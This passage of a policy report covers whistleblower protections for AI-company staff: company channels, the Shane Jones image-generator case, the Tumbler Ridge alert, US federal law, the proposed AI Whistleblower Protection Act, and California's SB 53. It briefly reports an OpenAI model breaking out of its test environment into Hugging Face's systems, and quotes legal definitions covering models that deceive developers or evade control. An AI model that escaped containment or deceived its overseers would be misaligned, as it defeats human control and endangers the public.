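The most useful score for the engineer is the one for protecting people who report that a company deceived outsiders or suppressed test results. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10 and OpenAI scored 2. In its survey answers, OpenAI didn't list misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public among the concerns its policy explicitly covers. At OpenAI, the engineer could still report the omission under one of the policy's broader headings, but she would have to argue that it fits.

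A company with a good written policy can still pursue its critics. Meta's written policy scored fairly well, but the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir about it. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case concerns Meta's conduct as a social media company, but an AI researcher at Meta would have reason to consider it before criticising the company publicly.

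### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

If a company's managers have already decided to release a model, they may take a report about it no further. Two developers each have a body above management that could, in principle, overrule its managers.

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and it became an independent body of directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The board appoints the committee's members. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI addresses the committee's safety concerns. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

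These formal powers are strong, but the committee can use them only on problems it knows about. Its members are part-time directors who depend heavily on staff to tell them what the tests found. Under the January 2026 policy, Compliance decides whether to pass on an employee's safety concern. OpenAI appears to have reported to the index that staff can take concerns to a board member or committee, but the policy lists neither as a channel. Employees can still write to the directors, as three safety researchers did after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026.

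OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which sits below the board, reviews whether models meet the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders can override the group's advice, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. The institute also criticized Google DeepMind, saying it was unclear which body there, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

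Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company a say over its board. The company chose the first trustees, who then elect their successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain decisions that could significantly change the company.

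The trust therefore works mostly by choosing directors, which is slow. If the engineer worked at Anthropic and found the omitted test a week before release, the trustees could replace directors who ignored it, but probably not within a week. Anthropic reportedly also needs approval from both the board and the trust before it proceeds with a model on the grounds that the model adds only marginal risk. That would let the trustees block some decisions directly, but only if the company admits it is relying on that argument.

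The trust's independence is limited because, under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Staff also have no obvious way to reach the trustees. The reporting route that AIWI described in December 2025 led to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the president, so a trustee might hear about a serious breach only from the executives responsible for it.

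Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, who could be a second source of information for the board and the trust. They would help in the engineer's case only if Anthropic gave them the test record, or enough access to notice that it was missing.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

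Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, began testing the company's AI image generator in late 2023 and concluded that its safeguards were easy to get around. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model produced the images. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He said Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, which he did.

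In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, his complaint to the FTC reported that the product, Copilot Designer, generated harmful content, including sexualised violence and images of minors. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public.

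In January, Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated the technique Jones reported and found that it did not bypass their safety filters. In March, Microsoft added that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and encouraged employees to use them, which Jones had already done. Microsoft's January answer could justify rejecting his report about that technique, but it doesn't explain why the product could still make the images he described in March.

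Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts Jones had highlighted. The timing suggests that publicity led Microsoft to act after three months of internal reports had not, although engineers may already have been working on a fix. The demand that Jones delete his letter restricted what he could publish, but it may not have been meant to suppress his warning. The lawyers may have wanted to keep a working method of attack offline until Microsoft had checked it.

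### The alarm before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

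On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI learned only after the attack that she had opened a second account, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

OpenAI said that it reported users to the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. It also said that it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Both concerns are legitimate, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will see many violent fantasies, and most of the people who write them will never hurt anyone.

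Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the attack. The local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns. But a report would have given them new information. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

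Who made the decision and why is now in dispute. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators reported to him and public relations played no part.

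One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. The evidence for the internal debate is much stronger, because OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. More evidence may follow, since the province has also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*) and the company has lost a bid to keep the attacker's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

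A better whistleblowing channel might have made no difference here, because the employees told the people with the power to act, and those people disagreed. Under OpenAI's current policy, Compliance could well have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision, and closed the review. Such employees need someone outside the chain of command who can reconsider the decision itself. OpenAI instead promised to strengthen its procedures for contacting the police and to set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. Those changes could help with future dangerous users, but they don't give employees who report a danger a right of appeal.

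### How many AI workers stay silent

Surveys are the main evidence about people who, unlike Jones and the OpenAI staff, did not speak up, and that evidence is poor. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. For 54 per cent, it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

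Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, ran the survey. Such firms often publish surveys to attract press coverage, and striking numbers attract more of it. Nobody can apply the 82 per cent figure to staff at OpenAI or Anthropic unless the agency shows how many people answered and how it found them. "AI workers" could include anyone from a researcher training frontier models to a salesman at a small software company.

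The question was also broad. It covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so keeping quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count the same as keeping quiet about a model's help with biological weapons. Many people who stay quiet in a meeting also raise the matter privately afterwards. The survey suggests that some AI workers censor themselves and worry about their reputation and equity when they do, but it can't show how common this is at frontier developers or how many serious dangers went unreported.

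The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed a more relevant group, current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies, and found that a large share didn't know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One person in its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage anyone thinking about making a report. But the initiative gives no sample size, and, as with its survey on trust in government, worried people were probably more likely to take part. The interviews are therefore much more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

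No representative survey of frontier developers' staff appears to be public. The companies could easily run one, since they have full staff lists and could hire an outside firm to question employees anonymously. The index's standard of good practice includes such a survey, in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

Companies could also publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what happened to each and how many of the people who reported have since left. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The index gave all nine AI companies zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. A low number of reports can mean either that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. A George Washington University study of nearly two million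 internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This may be because well-run companies attract more reports and also break fewer laws, but the finding gives executives little reason to treat an absence of reports as a good sign.

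## What United States federal law protects, and the proposed AI whistleblower act

Employees who don't trust an internal channel can go to the government, but federal law protects only some of them from retaliation. No single federal statute covers all whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal, but it has not yet passed one for AI.

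### Reports of securities fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

Officials first read the law narrowly. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

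The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It can protect employees of private developers, because a private company that lies to its investors may also be breaking securities law. But in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect someone who has told only their employer. If the company fired the evaluation engineer after she had reported the omitted test only to her manager, she would have no claim under Dodd-Frank.

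Under either law, she would need a reasonable belief that the omission broke securities rules, most plausibly by misleading investors. That argument is fairly strong if the company cited its safety report when selling shares, but it fails if investors knew about the test result and only the public didn't.

### Government staff and contractors

Federal employees have broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most of them report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. To decide whether a danger qualifies, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The timing factor makes it harder to win a case about a model that a company has not yet built.

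The Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a civil servant who tests models at the Commerce Department, and it can protect disclosures to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some overnight flights. But the act doesn't protect the public release of information that a statute keeps secret, which may include a developer's trade secrets.

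Another law, section 4712 of title 41, protects employees of companies with federal contracts or grants, including when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the engineer's company sells its models to the government, this may be her best federal protection today. It would cover a report to Congress, an inspector general or a person at the company responsible for investigating misconduct. However, a court might require the danger to be connected with the government's contract.

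Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. If the company won a federal contract by hiding the test result, the engineer could sue and receive a share of any money recovered.

These laws give little protection to an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, if her employer has no federal contracts and its investors know about the danger. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) apply present law to the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. They conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

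### How the contributing-factor test works

A worker whose report is protected must still show a link between the report and the punishment. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the contributing-factor test for this, and the proposed AI act would too. In both, the test comes from section 42121(b) of title 49, an aviation safety law.

Suppose that a statute covers the engineer's report. Six weeks after she makes it, the company fires her in a reorganisation that removes five jobs from a team of forty. She had missed two deadlines, which the company gives as its reason for choosing her. A message from her manager also complains that her report has become a distraction. The case would then proceed as follows:

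1. The engineer must prove that she made a protected report, that the company knew about it, that it fired her and that the report contributed to the decision. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The timing and the message would probably be enough.
2. The company must then prove that it would have fired her even if she had never made the report. It has to do so by clear and convincing evidence, which means that its account is highly probable. A list of planned job cuts that included her name and predated her report would be strong evidence.
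3. If the company can't prove this, she wins, even if her missed deadlines also influenced the decision.

She doesn't have to prove that the reorganisation was a sham or that the company meant to punish her. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require proof of intent to punish. The case involved a research analyst who lost his job after complaining that colleagues had pressed him to slant his reports.

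Courts apply a "but-for" test to retaliation claims under the main federal law on workplace discrimination. Under that test, she would have to prove that she would probably have kept her job if she had not made the report. If a judge thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired her anyway, she would lose, because she would have shown only a 40 per cent chance that the report made the difference. She would win under the contributing-factor test, because 60 per cent is well short of highly probable. At 95 per cent, she would probably lose under both tests. Courts don't usually assign percentages, but many real cases involve mixed motives, and the choice of test can decide who wins them.

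### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill is short, with one section of definitions and one on retaliation.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work, so it could apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to frontier developers. The engineer and the salesman would have the same protection, although the engineer could more easily show that her belief about a biology test was reasonable.

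They could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". Poorly guarded model weights would qualify. A trick that makes a chatbot give dangerous answers probably wouldn't, because nobody acquires the model that way.

The proposed act defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would fill much of the gap in present law, because it would cover such failures even when they break no law.

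In a paper published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that those words would require a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

This overstates the burden, since the bill also protects a worker who *reasonably believes* that the company failed to respond. But the wording could leave someone unprotected if they report a danger on the day they find it, before the company has had a chance to respond. Congress could fix that by protecting reports of the danger itself, as the Whistleblower Protection Act does.

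The bill protects reports to four kinds of recipient:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the expertise to understand the engineer's evidence, but it tests models and doesn't regulate companies, so an employer could argue that it is not a "regulatory agency". Until Congress settles that point, the engineer would be safer reporting to a congressional committee as well.

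### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

The bill forbids an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker for lawfully reporting. A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed it in bad faith, the worker can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

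The bill gives workers less time to file a claim than the six years Legal 500 describes. A court case must start within six years of the retaliation and within three years of when the worker learned, or should have learned, the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. The Labor Department complaint has a separate deadline of just 90 days, under the rules in section 42121(b). A worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer could miss that deadline and so never reach court. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

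A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite Shah v. Skillz, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. An Anthropic engineer gets about half her pay in equity, so if a court counted only cash salary as lost pay, doubling it would give her roughly her total pay. The company would then pay little or no penalty, and she might still lose shares she had already earned.

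No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't force a worker into private arbitration before they file a claim. The engineer's confidentiality agreement therefore couldn't take away her right to report to Congress.

### What the bill leaves out

The proposed AI whistleblower act doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public. Under it, Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who reported flaws in an image generator, might have had protection for his letter to the Federal Trade Commission, but not for his open letter on LinkedIn. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. They call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, but MacLean's case shows that federal employees already have some protection for it.

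Many outside evaluators would also be unprotected. If an evaluation organisation tests a model as an unpaid partner, its researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Sayidali and colleagues note that the developer can also cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

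The ban on waivers helps a person who has already decided to report, but it doesn't stop a company from using an intimidating confidentiality agreement. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits such agreements for reports of securities violations. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, as evidence that these agreements deter reports.

The bill also does not pay whistleblowers a reward or fine companies that retaliate. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, and would let foreign employees whose visas are at risk stay and work temporarily. Rewards would be harder to design than at the SEC, which pays them from penalties it collects, because a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty.

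### The engineer's case under the bill

The engineer would have a fairly strong case if she took the document to her manager and a congressional committee. The company's own threshold is good evidence of a specific danger, and releasing the model without disclosing the result looks like a failure to respond appropriately. The company might reply that safeguards it added after the test made the model safe to release, but she could still have protection if she reasonably believed they were inadequate.

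The company's possible breach of California's ban on false statements would not qualify her for the bill's protection, because the bill covers only breaches of federal law. The bill also would not protect her if she gave the document to a newspaper, even if everything in it was true.

### The case against new protections

The first worry is that the bill could lead to leaks. It would let a worker give sensitive technical information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and it doesn't require recipients to store the information securely or keep it confidential. A leak could be dangerous if the evidence includes a model's answers about biological weapons. But federal employees and contractors can already take many concerns to Congress, and a secure office for receiving AI reports would reduce the risk better than leaving private-sector staff unprotected.

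Employers could also face opportunistic claims. A worker who expects to lose their job could file a safety report first, leaving the company to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence. Under section 42121(b), the Labor Department can order a worker who files a frivolous complaint to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. Gitau and colleagues would strengthen such claims by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. However, the reasonable-belief requirement would exclude many weak claims, and the early record of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that officials are willing to dismiss cases.

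A better objection is that the definitions are vague. The bill defines AI so broadly that it includes most software that learns from data, then excludes common commercial products that contain AI, "such as a word processor". It is unclear how this would apply to a word processor with a frontier model built in. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised a similar concern about another bill, which would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build one into software for analysing prescriptions. Broad wording does less harm in a whistleblower law, which only bars companies from punishing people, but vague terms also leave workers unsure whether they are protected.

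### Progress in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The Senate version, S. 1792, went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee in 2025 to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They argued that past disclosures about technology had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

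In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote.

Grassley also tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress went into recess. This procedure skips a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting. The attempt failed, and it is not publicly clear who objected or why. Other AI bills failed the same way at about that time. Paul blocked the kill-switch bill on 16 September, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

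S. 1792 was still pending in November. It will expire if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill and begin the committee process again.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill has support in both parties, so a new version has a reasonable chance of advancing. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

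### Other federal bills and state law

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act are three broader proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Employees could then send warnings to a federal agency able to understand them and act on them. But creating the regulator wouldn't stop companies from firing employees who contacted it. To prevent that, Congress would need to include a ban on retaliation or also pass Grassley's bill.

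The FRONTIER Act may include whistleblower protections. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026), a newspaper column, lists them among the act's requirements, but it appears to describe the version that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July. That version came from a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which also had whistleblower protections.

The July version of Trahan's bill would have moved frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Trahan's office, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Replacing all of California's frontier AI law might also have removed the whistleblower protections for AI staff that it contains. Trahan has since revised the bill, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Grassley's bill has no clause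 overriding state law, so the engineer could rely on California's protections as well.

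## California's frontier AI law and other state protections

Some states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, and it protects certain employees who report those risks. The publishing requirement also helps whistleblowers, because a developer that ignores it breaks the law, and California already protected employees who report lawbreaking.

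Anthropic supported the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

### Which companies and dangers the law covers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and run an anonymous reporting channel.

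In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers under California's law, and OpenAI as the only large frontier developer. The list is probably longer now, because training runs keep growing. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions.

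The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
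- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangers from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, dangers from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

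A critical safety incident usually involves harm that has already happened. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by access to or theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

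### Reports of danger and reports of lawbreaking

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent these reports.

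Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. It protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. They can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

Because of SB 53, those violations now include making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, omitting information from a release report, failing to report a critical safety incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees previously had no protection for correcting a company's statements about its framework.

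Neither statute protects contractors or outside evaluation organisations, although a contractor who works full-time for a single developer on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

### How the anonymous channel must work

A large developer must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. The employee needs only to believe in good faith that the information shows such a danger or breach. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

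The quarterly rule could matter at OpenAI, where the Compliance team decides whether to send a safety concern to the board's safety committee. If an employee reports a catastrophic danger through the anonymous channel, the directors should learn of it even if Compliance closes the case. But they might not hear for three months, and the company could have released the model by then.

If the report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. However, the statute doesn't forbid the company from sharing it, and it doesn't specify who should investigate instead.

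The law also gives companies a lot of freedom in how they run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive whom employees might need to accuse. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which is easier if only a small safety team can use the channel. An employee can properly use the channel with only a good-faith belief, but without "reasonable cause" for that belief, they have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

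### How the law treats the engineer and the salesman

The evaluation engineer is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons. She could report the omitted test as a danger. Its result is strong evidence if the company set its threshold at the point where a model could help someone kill many people. If the company set the threshold much lower, as an early warning, she would need to explain why the result still suggested a risk of catastrophe.

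She could also report a breach of the law. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results in its release report, and omitting the worst result could violate that duty and the ban on misleading statements. The company might reply that a summary needn't mention every test, or that it left this one out because the test was faulty. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Even if the company won that argument, the engineer would still be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that it had broken the law.

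The Commerce Department's AI testing centre appears to be a "federal authority" under California's law, so an employee could probably report concerns there. The Institute for Law & AI warns that members of Congress may not count as a federal authority, whereas Senator Grassley's federal bill would clearly protect reports to them.

The salesman is probably not a covered employee. He could still report the omission as a violation, but he would be in a much worse position if the company had published the bad result and released the model anyway.

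| Situation | Engineer | Salesman |
|---|---|---|
| The company omits the result, and the employee tells the Attorney General | Protected, whether she reports a danger or a breach | Protected if he reasonably believes the company broke the law |
| The company publishes the result, follows its framework and releases a dangerous model, and the employee tells the Attorney General | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic | Probably unprotected |
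| The employee wants to use the anonymous channel | The company must allow it | May depend on the company |
| The employee gives the document to a newspaper | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If the engineer had tested the model under a secret government contract, she would need legal advice before relying on the state law.

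### Remedies and the Attorney General's summaries

If the company retaliated, the engineer or the salesman could sue under the contributing-factor test. Under SB 53, a court can order the company to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees. It can also grant the engineer a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A temporary order could be worth more than compensation years later to a foreign worker whose visa depends on the job.

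A developer that lies about catastrophic risk or ignores its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the state's Labor Commissioner can fine it only $10,000 for retaliating against the employee who reported the violation. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that such a fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit might deter it, because a well-paid engineer's lost earnings could easily exceed the fine.

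From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will include only anonymised and combined information, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. The summaries should at least show whether covered employees use the law. The salesman's report might not appear in them, because the requirement covers only reports made under SB 53's whistleblower rules.

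### Disputes over what SB 53 leaves out

No court appears to have settled who counts as a covered employee. The term could be read narrowly to include only a company's safety team, or just the members who work on catastrophic risks. It could also be read to include everyone in information security, because the whistleblower rules treat a theft of model weights that causes only financial loss as a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did before resigning from Anthropic, would have more reason to doubt that they are covered.

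Safety staff are probably best placed to judge these dangers, so their reports should be better informed, which is one argument for limiting this protection to them. But the law already requires reasonable cause for the belief, a standard that an uninformed salesman would struggle to meet. The limit also leaves a well-informed salesman unprotected if he reports a danger that involves no legal violation, however good his evidence.

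The high threshold of harm is harder to defend. Read literally, the law doesn't protect an employee who warns of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A human-directed cyberattack doesn't qualify as a catastrophic risk at any scale, because the definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. Legislators did mean to target only the most severe dangers. Reports of lawbreaking have no such threshold, so an employee can show that the company ignored its own safety framework without estimating how many people might die, but only if the framework addressed the danger.

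The Institute for Law & AI considers "reasonable cause to believe" a fairly generous standard because it can protect people who turn out to be wrong. But the institute worries that the standard applies to a catastrophe of a particular size. Nobody can calculate precisely how many deaths a new model might cause, and employees who are unsure whether their estimate is good enough may stay quiet.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public warnings, even when the danger is imminent. If the authorities ignore the engineer and she then publishes only the fact that the model crossed the threshold, she hasn't released its answers about biological weapons. The risk of releasing those answers is therefore a poor reason to leave her unprotected.

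Officials who receive a warning may lack the expertise to understand the evidence. The Institute for Law & AI urges the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to acquire specialist expertise, and notes that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The law also divides information awkwardly between the two offices. Developers send incident reports to the emergency office, but SB 53 doesn't list that office among the recipients for an employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law. The Attorney General can pass such warnings to other state agencies or the federal government, which would let the Attorney General's office draw on their expertise until it has its own.

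### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026, according to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final act adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk but contains no whistleblower protections.

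According to the law firm Cooley, the December version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers, but the March amendments removed that section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment. Davis Polk, another law firm, confirms that the final act has no such protections.

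New York's general whistleblower law still protects workers in the state. It covers contractors as well as employees and, unlike California's, doesn't require the reported conduct to be illegal. In New York, the salesman might therefore be protected if he reported a lawful but dangerous release, which he probably wouldn't be in California. The engineer would not have a right to an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates there, but she also wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people were at risk.

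New York may also find it easier to pay for expertise, because large developers must pay a fee towards the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will receive their incident reports and can write further rules.

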